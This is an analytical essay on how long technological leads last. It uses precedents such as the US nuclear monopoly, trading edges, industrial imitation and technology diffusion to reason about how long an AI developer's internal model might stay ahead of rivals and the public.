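States can also protect secrets in ways that companies can't. Imperial China made it a capital crime to reveal how silk was made, and wartime Britain could prosecute a codebreaker who talked, whereas an AI researcher can usually resign and join a competitor. But a country at war may devote much of its economy to copying an enemy's weapon, which tends to shorten leads. Which effect is larger is hard to say, so it isn't obvious whether to adjust the durations up or down.

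These durations also measure the gap between the first and second holders. Britain never intended to sell tanks to the public, whereas an AI developer normally wants to sell access to its models. Using this class to forecast when the public will get an equivalent would be a mistake unless the developer or its government had decided to keep the model for internal use permanently.

Bostrom notes that an AI could be especially easy to steal, since it is software that fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals the plans for a stealth fighter still faces years of manufacturing problems, but someone who steals a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Tacit knowledge would not protect that model, but it might protect the developer's lead in the longer run, because the thief would not necessarily know how to train the next one.

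## The nuclear monopoly and the forecasts of its end

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the most commonly cited precedent for an AI lead. Its length is well documented, and scientists, generals and intelligence analysts tried to predict when it would end, so a forecaster can check which of their methods worked.

### How much of the monopoly was usable

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. The monopoly therefore lasted just over 49 months, the figure Bostrom used in his table of technology races. Counting from Hiroshima shortens it by only three weeks. Americans learned when the monopoly ended because their government was watching for a Soviet test. As Burr explains in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Soviet leaders wanted to keep their test secret and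 did not know that Washington could detect it.

For much of that time the United States had few bombs. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that at the end of the war it was making enough enriched uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. It was also making plutonium bombs, but as late as 1948 the arsenal held fewer than 100 bombs. Relatively slow B-29 and B-36 bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet jet fighters.

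Writers on AI strategy disagree about whether the four-year US nuclear monopoly lasted long enough to be decisive. Those who think it did point out that only the United States could destroy a city with a single bomb, so its rivals could not retaliate in kind. Sceptics answer that the United States could not have delivered enough bombs to cripple a large industrial economy, and that it never managed to impose its will on the Soviet Union.

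The diplomatic record mostly supports the sceptics. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told President Truman he doubted that the bomb could change how the Soviet government treated its citizens (*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, 1945). That autumn James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came home from talks with the Soviets disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, according to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948.

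The monopoly may have restrained Stalin elsewhere. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the atomic spies achieved, recounts that in 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would now deter them.

The sceptics seem right about the four years the monopoly lasted. A ten-year monopoly could have been very different, because the United States began to mass-produce bombs only after 1950. If a usable advantage required a large arsenal, that advantage had barely begun when the monopoly ended.

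### The forecasts

According to OSTI, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, wrote in September 1944 that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and several colleagues on the bomb project sent the War Department a warning, now known as *The "Franck Report"* (1945). They thought other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration of a bomb to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

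General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer wait. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports three different estimates he gave in the autumn of 1945. In September he said the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy, and that twenty was more likely.

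The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA, produced the government's official forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from October 1946 to five days before the Soviet test.

The table compares how long each forecaster expected to wait with how long the wait turned out to be.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
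| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3 to 4 years | 4.9 years |
| June 1945 | Franck Report (counting from Hiroshima) | 3 to 4 years | 4.1 years |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | 3.9 years |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years | 3.8 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | About 3.5 years |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 3 to 7 years | 2.8 years |
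| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Probably over 5 years, almost certainly over 3 | 1.7 years |
| July 1948 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 5 years, or 2 at the earliest | 1.2 years |
| August 24, 1949 | Office of Reports and Estimates | About 4 years, or 1 at the earliest | 5 days |

The Franck Report came closest, since the Soviet test took place three weeks after the report's range ended. Bush and Conant's range ended 11 months too early if they were counting from the date they wrote, but it was almost exactly right if they were counting from the first American bomb.

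Every later forecast in the table was too long, and so were most of the others. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory where the first reactor ran, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need until at least 1952 and that 1970 would not surprise him. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, wrote the same year that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come". He later admitted this was a bad guess. Senator Arthur Vandenberg made a rare forecast that was too short, writing in December 1945 that the Soviets might need only two years. Within six months he had changed this to no more than five.

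Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits the Air Force as the only institution to correctly predict the date of the first Soviet bomb. That is weak evidence of skill, because the Air Force had a reason to want the threat to be near. As Gordin points out, it would deliver American bombs, while the Navy had a reason to hope for a long wait and predicted one.

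Forecasting a wide range didn't help much either. In September 1945, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported that the best-qualified experts expected the Soviets to need between four and twenty years to end the American monopoly. The Soviets took almost exactly four. Patterson had stressed the top of the range, telling Truman that the monopoly would not last beyond twenty years.

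The official forecasts of the first Soviet nuclear test got worse as the test approached. In October 1946 the analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953, but by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury describes their projections as becoming more precise and less accurate.

Part of the trouble was that many people kept saying "five years", whatever the date. The Soviets were accumulating uranium, reactors and trained engineers, so the estimate should have fallen each year. A constant estimate would make sense if the monopoly had the same chance of ending each year, which would be about 18% for an average wait of five years. Gordin adds that most forecasters never defined "having the bomb". It could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile, so someone could repeat the same number while forecasting a different event.

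### What the forecasters reasoned from

Groves based his forecast mainly on the state of Soviet industry. The historian Vince Houghton, in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, writes that Groves consulted the American companies that had built the Manhattan Project's factories. An official at DuPont, which had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told him that Soviet workers had let machinery "pound itself to death". At a meeting on June 1, 1945, DuPont's president estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, even with the basic plans. The vice president of Union Carbide estimated that a plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion would take them at least ten years.

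Not all the officials at that meeting drew the same conclusion as Groves. They belonged to the Interim Committee, which advised on nuclear policy and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, put the American lead in production facilities at three to ten years. Groves became more confident in his estimate of twenty years. In June 1948 he wrote that the Soviets would have needed a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints in 1945.

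Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way you did, for the mistaken forecasts. For example, the Union Carbide estimate may have been reasonable for a diffusion plant, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and did not need one. A forecaster who considers only how long the hardest route takes will overestimate how long a lead lasts if the follower can take an easier one.

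The physicists started from Soviet science. The Franck Report argued that the basic facts of nuclear power had been well understood in Russia since 1940 and that Russian scientists had enough experience to retrace the American steps within a few years. It added that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to lack large uranium deposits. Bethe and Seitz examined each country's incentives, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium.

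Gordin thinks the physicists' forecasts were closer partly for the wrong reasons. The uranium shortage and ruined industry that Groves focused on did slow the Soviets most. Neither he nor the physicists foresaw how ruthlessly Stalin would push the programme past these obstacles.

The intelligence analysts based their forecast on the American timetable and on geology. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor. The Americans had reached that stage in December 1942 and needed about 31 more months to build a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

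The method behind that calculation was better than the date it produced. The first Soviet reactor had started running on December 25, 1946, and adding the same interval to that date gives August 1949. The close match with the actual test date is partly luck, because worse uranium slowed the Soviets while stolen designs helped them. Still, the analysts' main errors were counting from a date five months too late and treating a central estimate as a minimum. They then moved the likely date back to 1953, mainly because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium and equipment.

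The analysts had evidence against a uranium shortage. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, whereas the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts concluded, based on pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviets did not have the ore to produce so much. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

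Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly. Groves knew better than anyone how much work the bomb had taken, and he also knew that the United States and its allies had secretly bought up nearly all the known uranium. He knew far less about what the Soviets were doing. Staff at a leading AI developer could make the same mistake, since they know how hard their own model was to build and may know little about their rivals' progress.

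### How the monopoly ended

Hiroshima settled the largest uncertainty, whether a bomb would work. Before then, a government had to risk enormous sums on a project that might fail. Ord notes that the Soviets expanded their programme immediately after the bombing. The Franck Report had foreseen this, and suggested that without a demonstration other countries might join the race only reluctantly. But Soviet spies had already reported the American and British projects, so keeping the bomb's feasibility secret would have delayed Stalin only to a limited extent.

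Within six days of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it had made the bomb. Groves wanted to draw a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Gordin's view that the Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of engineers. Ord considers it less useful to them, because spies had already supplied much of the content. Both could be right, since a government can share a published book with thousands of engineers more easily than stolen documents. The censors also accidentally drew attention to reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down, by deleting a sentence about it from the second edition. The Soviets compared the two editions line by line and realised that the problem must be important.

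Spies passed the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material. In 1943 they revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. This helped the Soviets get round Western control of good ore, because their poor ore was adequate for making plutonium, while enriching it for a uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. Because it came from both, the Soviets were confident that it was genuine, and they copied it for their first test.

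Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets range from nothing to three years. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. The historian David Holloway thought that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that it saved them two to three years. Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts that the stolen data necessarily saved any time, because the Soviets checked it so laboriously, though he accepts that it spared them much uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems persuasive, but Holloway's figure is still an informed guess. If the whole range is possible, the monopoly would have lasted between four and about seven years without spies.

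Gordin says that none of the estimates he discusses explicitly allowed for espionage. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz all pointed to 1951, when Holloway thinks an unaided Soviet programme might have succeeded. They may have judged Soviet abilities well and missed the date because they left out theft. Groves's forecast would have been wrong by more than a decade even without espionage.

Finally, Stalin ran a crash programme. He could take resources from an impoverished population without facing unrest, send prospectors across Central Asia and strip factories from occupied Europe. The head of the Soviet project said that captured German uranium alone brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. Even so, the Soviets did not beat the Manhattan Project's time of about three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has beaten it since.

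### What carries over to AI

Espionage is the feature of the nuclear monopoly most likely to recur. Ord guesses that even if an AI group had security like that at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, its key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He accepts that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including large spy networks and many Western sympathisers. But AI companies are easier targets in other ways. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that private firms lack anything like the government's security clearance system, and that spying on them carries lighter penalties, so more people may be willing to spy for money.

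How much a rival would gain from stealing ideas depends on why the leader is ahead. If the lead comes from a simple idea, as with the plutonium bomb's design, a spy could remove most of that lead. If the leader has trained a similar model with far more computing power, knowing its methods would help much less, because the rival would still lack the computing power. Researchers' judgment about which experiments to try is also hard to steal.

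Proof of feasibility also matters in AI, but probably less than it did for nuclear weapons. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, its rivals were already spending heavily on more capable models, so the news is unlikely to have changed their plans as much as Hiroshima changed Stalin's. If a developer kept quiet about an internal model, its rivals wouldn't have even that information.

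AI chips are only partly comparable to uranium. Export controls can keep chips from a rival country, but two developers in the same country can usually buy from the same suppliers. The uranium shortage is therefore a better guide to an American lead over China than to one American company's lead over another.

The United States needed years to build a nuclear arsenal, whereas an AI developer can copy a trained model at once and run as many copies as its chips allow. Its staff could have a usable advantage from the first day. An AI lead much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly might therefore be worth more to its holder.

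Like the figures from the other military cases, the 49 months measure the gap between one state and the next, not how long the public has to wait. The number is easier to apply if we change its scale, as Kahneman and Tversky suggest. The Americans took 6.5 years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, with a major government commitment for the last three. The Soviet lag was therefore about 0.6 times the full American development time, or 1.4 times the period of major commitment. For a model that took its developer 12 months to build, those ratios imply a lead of about 8 or 16 months. The second estimate is twice the first only because it counts the American project as starting later.

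## Trading edges and industrial monopolies

The nuclear monopoly is a single case, while finance and industry offer thousands of cases. Exchanges record every order, companies publish accounts, and product launches have dates, so economists can measure advantages that their holders would prefer to keep secret.

Estimates of how long trading edges and industrial monopolies last run from millionths of a second to decades, partly because they measure two different things. The *life of a single edge* is how long one signal, product or process gives its holder something that rivals lack. The *life of a renewed lead* is how long the holder stays ahead by replacing old edges with new ones. A drug company can lose every patent it held in 1980 and still be the most profitable firm in its industry. Mythos Preview is a single edge for Anthropic's staff. They were using a newer unreleased model within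 months, so their lead over the public could last much longer than the advantage Mythos Preview gave them.

### Why using a trading edge erodes it

In trading, an edge is knowledge or ability that lets a trader predict prices better, or react to them faster, than others. Suppose a trader works out that a share selling for $100 is really worth $110. She has to buy shares to profit, and her buying uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price. Other traders can't see her research, but they can see that somebody keeps buying, so they raise their own prices in case the buyer knows something.

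Albert Kyle, an economist, worked out how much of an edge disappears this way in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In his model, dealers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell an informed order from the random orders of other investors. They raise the price by an amount λ for each share that people want to buy on balance. If the price starts at *p*, the true value is *v* and the informed trader orders *x* shares, she expects to pay *p* + λ*x* for each. Her expected profit is

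*x*(*v* − *p* − λ*x*),

which is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*)/2λ. Putting that back into the price gives (*p* + *v*)/2 on average. Her own order therefore closes half the gap between the price and the true value, whatever λ is. In the example the price rises to $105. If she can trade many times she will spread her orders out, but by the end the price reflects everything she knew. Nobody has to leak her secret or copy her method.

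AI models mostly don't wear out with use the way trading edges do. Using a model to write software doesn't make it worse at writing software. Some uses do erode, however, because each attack through a zero-day vulnerability gives defenders a chance to notice the flaw and fix it. The trading record is therefore a better guide to how long a particular stock of exploits or market predictions will last than to how long the model that produced them will stay ahead.

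### How fast published signals weaken

The best statistics on trading edges come from signals that academics have published. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 company characteristics that 80 earlier studies had used to predict stock returns. For most of these, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They compared each signal's returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time between the end of those years and publication, and the years after publication.

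The average signal earned 0.58% a month in the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Statistical flukes should vanish in new data, so they explain at most the 26% drop. They may explain less, because some investors may have learned about the signal before publication and started trading on it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest of the decline, at least 32 percentage points, to investors who learned from the published work.

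Returns weakened slowly. On average, 56 months passed between the end of a study's data and its publication. In the first 12 months after the data ended, average returns matched those in the original sample. After that they were more than 0.2 percentage points a month lower, and they stayed around that level until the end of the second year after publication. They were about 0.4 points below the original average in the third and fourth years and 0.34 points below it after the fifth, when about 42% of the original return was left. McLean and Pontiff advise caution about these yearly figures because splitting the data by year leaves less for each estimate.

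Other results fit the idea that competition caused the decline. After publication, investors traded the affected shares more and bet more against those the signal ranked badly. Returns fell more for signals with higher original returns. Signals that relied on volatile, rarely traded shares kept more of their returns, presumably because they were riskier and more expensive to exploit.

Under the definition of an insider advantage, exclusive use ends when the signal is published, even though the signal may stay profitable for years. The 58% figure measures how much an edge shrinks, so converting it into a duration requires deciding how much shrinkage counts as the end. It also does not directly measure what happens to signals that a trading firm never reveals.

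Recently published signals seem to weaken more. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, measured the fall in each strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. The average fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication, and the year alone explained 30% of the variation among strategies. Edges may now disappear faster. Falck and his colleagues also consider another explanation, that more of the later signals never had a real edge and were published as flukes because researchers test so many.

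### Races that last milliseconds

Some trading edges disappear almost immediately. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, 2015) examines two investments that track the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one price moves, the other is briefly out of date, so a fast trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011.

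The median profit per opportunity barely changed between 2005 and 2011. Budish and his colleagues concluded that competition had raised the speed a trader needed to win without reducing the profit available. Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago that cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and rivals soon had faster connections. A firm still using its 2005 equipment in 2011 would have won almost nothing.

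*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, covers a later period on the London market. Its data include failed attempts to trade as well as successful ones, so the losers of each race can be identified. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and there was about one a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Although each opportunity was brief, few firms were able to compete for them, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

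How long each trading edge lasts can fall by more than 90% while the reward for being first stays the same. Likewise, if AI developers match each other's models faster, that alone does not make being ahead less valuable. The microsecond durations themselves are not a basis for forecasts about AI models, because they depend on cables and exchange computers.

### Medallion, an edge that has lasted decades

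Renaissance Technologies, a trading firm founded by the mathematician and former codebreaker James Simons, started its Medallion fund in 1988. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimates in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees, and 39% after them, through 2018. Few people expected anyone to beat the market by so much for so long. Because the fund is private, readers have to take these figures partly on trust. A forecaster would also be considering Medallion because it did so well out of thousands of funds.

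Medallion's edge lasted partly because of secrecy. Renaissance doesn't publish its methods, and its staff sign agreements not to disclose them or work for competitors. When two researchers left for a rival firm, Millennium, in the early 2000s, Renaissance sued, and the firms eventually settled. Staff can also invest in Medallion, which gives them a strong reason to stay. AI companies would struggle to copy all of this. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, while New York, where Renaissance is based, allows some of them.

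The firm also keeps the fund small. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993, later returned most outsiders' money, and pays out profits to hold the fund at roughly $10 billion. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to $126 billion in five years, and a fund that size would place orders large enough to move prices against itself, as in Kyle's model. Renaissance's funds for outside investors hold positions longer so that they can manage more money, and they have done far worse. According to press reports, Medallion gained 76% before fees in 2020, while the largest of those funds lost about a fifth of its value.

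Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund never relied on one signal. Jim Simons, the firm's founder, said in interviews that signals wear out over several years and that the firm has to keep finding new ones. Outsiders don't know how long each signal lasts, so we can't use Medallion to estimate the life of a single secret edge. Its record does show that a firm can renew a lead for more than thirty years in a market where published edges lose over half their strength.

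### How quickly industrial rivals catch up

Industrial rivals have to find out about an invention before they can copy it. Using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, detailed information about how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

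Some of this information travels through ordinary professional friendships. von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explains that engineers often need specialised, unpublished know-how that can be slow and expensive to work out themselves. They ask engineers at competing firms, who are the people most likely to have the answer. An engineer who helps can expect help in return. AI researchers have similar opportunities to talk, and many have worked for more than one developer.

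Even a competitor that knows how a product works needs time and money to copy it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and in around half the cases it was either below 40% or above 90%. Patents helped less than one might expect, since competitors had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

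That 70% isn't the length of a lead. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner counted the imitator's time from the start of its own work, so the lead also depends on when that work began. If the leader takes *D* months to develop a product and the imitator starts *s* months after the leader did, then

lead = *s* + 0.7*D* − *D* = *s* − 0.3*D*.

If a product took 30 months to develop and copying it takes 70% as long, an imitator that starts on launch day will finish 21 months after the leader. One that waits another year, until the details have leaked, will finish 33 months after. But an imitator that hears about the project 12 to 18 months into development and starts immediately will finish only 3 to 9 months after the leader. This gap is probably too short, because an imitator that starts early doesn't have a finished product to copy. For a rival that starts early enough, the formula even gives a negative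 lead, which suggests that the 70% figure can't hold for every imitator.

The Soviet lag of about 0.6 times the American development time should not be averaged with the similar 70% figure, because the lag ran from the first American bomb test to the first Soviet one.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how they protected the profits from their inventions. On a scale of 1 to 7, the managers rated being first at an average of 5.4 for new products and 5.1 for new manufacturing processes, compared with 4.3 and 3.5 for using patents to prevent copying. Secrecy scored 3.6 for products but 4.3 for processes, which makes sense because a customer can take a product apart, whereas a process stays inside the factory. An AI model that a developer only uses internally is closer to a process, because rivals cannot buy access and study its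 answers. The developer's lead should therefore last somewhat longer than the figures for products suggest.

*Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) starts from similar evidence that most innovations have no effective patent protection. In the paper's model, innovators rely on their lead time to recover what they spent, but slowing the spread of ideas to extend that lead leaves society worse off. The developer therefore has a reason to want a long lead even if it does not plan to do anything alarming with it.

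*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measures how long competitors took to begin entering the market after the commercial introduction of 46 major new products in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

The interval fell from 33 years to 3.4 over about 76 years, halving roughly every 23 years. At that rate, it would now be about nine months. However, 46 products spread over a century leave few for each period, and the extrapolation assumes that the same trend continued for another 50 years. The 3.4-year figure may be the safer choice, but both figures are measured from commercial launch, so they leave out the time when only the inventor's staff had the product.

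A pioneer's advantage also outlasts a competitor's arrival. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (1994) covers 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. Among surviving brands, the second entrant needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's market-share advantage. Customers' habits may explain much of that delay, but they matter less when the question is whether anyone else has an equivalent capability.

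### The Chamberlen forceps

A single edge occasionally lasts for generations. The Chamberlens were a family of Huguenot surgeons and midwives in England. Around 1600 one of them, probably Peter Chamberlen the Elder, invented forceps that could deliver a baby stuck in the birth canal. The usual alternatives often killed the child, the mother or both. The family kept the design secret for more than a century.

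By traditional accounts, the Chamberlens carried their forceps in a large covered box, sent everyone else out of the room and blindfolded the mother. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris. François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician, tested him with an exceptionally difficult case. The woman died, and Chamberlen did not make the sale. Other practitioners in England were using forceps by the 1720s, and Edmund Chapman described them in print in 1733. In 1813 the family's own instruments were found under a floor in a house in Essex.

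The edge lasted about 120 to 130 years, depending on whether it ended with the first known use by outsiders or with Chapman's book. The start date is uncertain by a decade or more. Counting to the discovery in Essex would add 80 years when doctors everywhere could already use forceps.

Very few people knew the Chamberlens' secret, and most of them were relatives who would inherit the business. They used the forceps in private, on patients who could not inspect them. A competent metalworker could have copied the simple design after one good look, so the long monopoly depended almost entirely on preventing that look. An AI developer can hide a model on its own computers just as effectively, but hundreds or thousands of employees may know how it was built, and they can leave. The Chamberlens are famous because their secret lasted so long, so their case proves that a secret can last a century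 but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### How long firms stay ahead

Company accounts can measure how long a firm keeps a lead that it renews with new products, because they include the profits from all of its products. Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli, in *Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2002), studied 6,772 American firms in 40 industries over about 25 years. They compared each firm with others in its industry on return on assets and on the ratio of market value to asset value. Only about 5% of the firms sustained superior performance for ten years or more, and 32 firms (under 0.5%) did so for twenty.

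Someone forecasting how long a developer that is already ahead will stay ahead needs the rate among leaders. The 5% is a share of all firms, most of which were never clearly superior, so it is not the chance that an existing lead will last ten years. If, for illustration, 20% of firms had been superior at some point, a quarter of those would have stayed superior for a decade.

A later paper, *Schumpeter's ghost* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2005), found that advantages had become significantly harder to sustain across a broad range of industries, including ones outside high technology and manufacturing. Firms that stayed ahead increasingly relied on a series of short advantages instead of one long one. Other researchers disagree about the trend. According to Lindskov (2021), some call "hypercompetition", in which aggressive rivals quickly erode every advantage, the new normal, while others question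 whether it exists.

Estimates also depend heavily on the model used. In *Performance persistence in the presence of higher‐order resources*, Wibbens (2019) estimated from 30 years of data on more than 4,000 American firms that a competitive advantage lasts about 18 years on average. The usual figure had been about five years, according to INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018). Wibbens's model included resources that don't earn profits themselves but improve the ones that do, such as a research department that keeps inventing products.

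A simplified version shows why such resources matter. Let *e* be the size of a firm's edge, and let *h* be what its research adds each year:

*e*(next year) = *a* × *e*(this year) + *h*(this year)

*h*(next year) = *b* × *h*(this year)

Suppose competition halves existing edges every year (*a* = 0.5), while the research department loses only 5% of its superiority a year (*b* = 0.95). With the research, the firm's lead eventually shrinks by only 5% a year, so it takes about 13.5 years to halve instead of one. An economist who looked only at the products would conclude that the firm's advantages were very short-lived.

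The 18-year estimate still comes from a model fitted to 30 years of data, so it deserves less confidence than a simple count. Profits are also an imperfect measure of capability, because a firm may stay profitable through its brand or a lack of competitors long after others can make the same products.

### Which figure fits which AI question

The table gives the start and end of each duration, and whether it describes a single edge or a renewed lead.

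| Evidence | Start and end | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and Pontiff | From publication, with no fixed end | Returns 58% lower on average | Single edge, once public |
| Budish, Cramton and Shim | Price gap opens to price gap closes | Median fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds | Single edge |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Start to end of a race to trade | Usually 5 to 10 microseconds | Single edge |
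| Medallion | 1988 to the present | More than 30 years | Renewed lead |
| Mansfield | Decision or invention to rivals' knowledge of it | 12 to 18 months, or about a year | Single edge, knowledge only |
| Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner | Imitator starts work to imitator's launch | About 70% of the innovator's time | Single edge |
| Agarwal and Gort | Commercial launch to competitors' entry | Fell from almost 33 years to 3.4 | Single edge |
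| Chamberlen forceps | Invention to use or publication by others | About 120 to 130 years | Single edge |
| Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002 | Superior performance begins to superior performance ends | Ten years or more for 5% of all firms | Renewed lead |
| Wibbens | Estimated duration of above-normal profits | About 18 years on average | Renewed lead |

The single-edge figures are relevant to forecasting when the public will have an equivalent of one named model, but they can't be used to forecast how long a developer's staff will have *something* better than the public has. Suppose staff get a new internal model every *g* months, and outsiders match each model *L* months after staff start using it. If *L* is at least as long as *g*, insiders are always ahead. With *L* at six months and *g* at four, no single advantage lasts longer than six months, but insiders stay ahead as long as the new models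 keep coming.

Eventually the developer will probably fail to produce one in time. If the chance of failure at each renewal is *q*, the average length of the whole lead is

*L* + *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

With the same values of six and four months, the lead averages 10 months if *q* is 50%, 42 months if it is 10%, and almost 17 years if it is 2%. Each model's own advantage lasts six months in all three cases, so even with perfect statistics on how fast rivals match individual models, we could not predict the length of a renewed lead from those statistics alone.

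The firm-level studies bear on *q*, but applying them to AI requires choosing whether to measure leads in calendar years or product generations. Suppose the firms behind Wibbens's 18-year figure released a new generation of products every three years, so that a typical lead lasted six generations. For an AI developer that releases a new model every four months, an 18-year lead would mean staying ahead through 54 models, while a six-generation lead would last only two years.

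## General-purpose technologies

Comparing AI with railways, electricity and computers is natural because many industries can use AI, it keeps improving, and it helps people invent other things. But most of the durations in this class measure how long countries took to start using technologies that were no longer secret. These technologies each took decades to spread around the world, so a forecaster who treats AI as the next one will expect a longer lead than any other class of precedents suggests, apart from rare cases such as the Chamberlen forceps.

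### How long countries take to adopt a technology

An *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and the date a country starts using it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. The 15 include electricity, railways and the internet, but also technologies that are not general-purpose, such as MRI scanners and a method of making steel.

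Many countries have no good record of when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Growth is usually fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows. If use is still climbing steeply in one country when it has levelled off in another, the first country probably started later. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), this method gave plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. The average adoption lag in that version was 47 years, but the median was only 35 because some countries adopted very late.

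Steamships show why the average adoption lag is a poor guide to the length of a lead. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted the technology in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Counted from the patent, Nigeria's lag was 171 years, but the United States did not have steamships to itself for nearly that long. The American lag was 25 years, and no country had a lead during that time.

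*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. It also reports how long the quickest tenth of countries took, which matters more here because a lead ends when the first rival catches up.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Time for a tenth of countries to adopt |
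|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 17 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 1 year |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 19 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 12 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 11 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 1 year |

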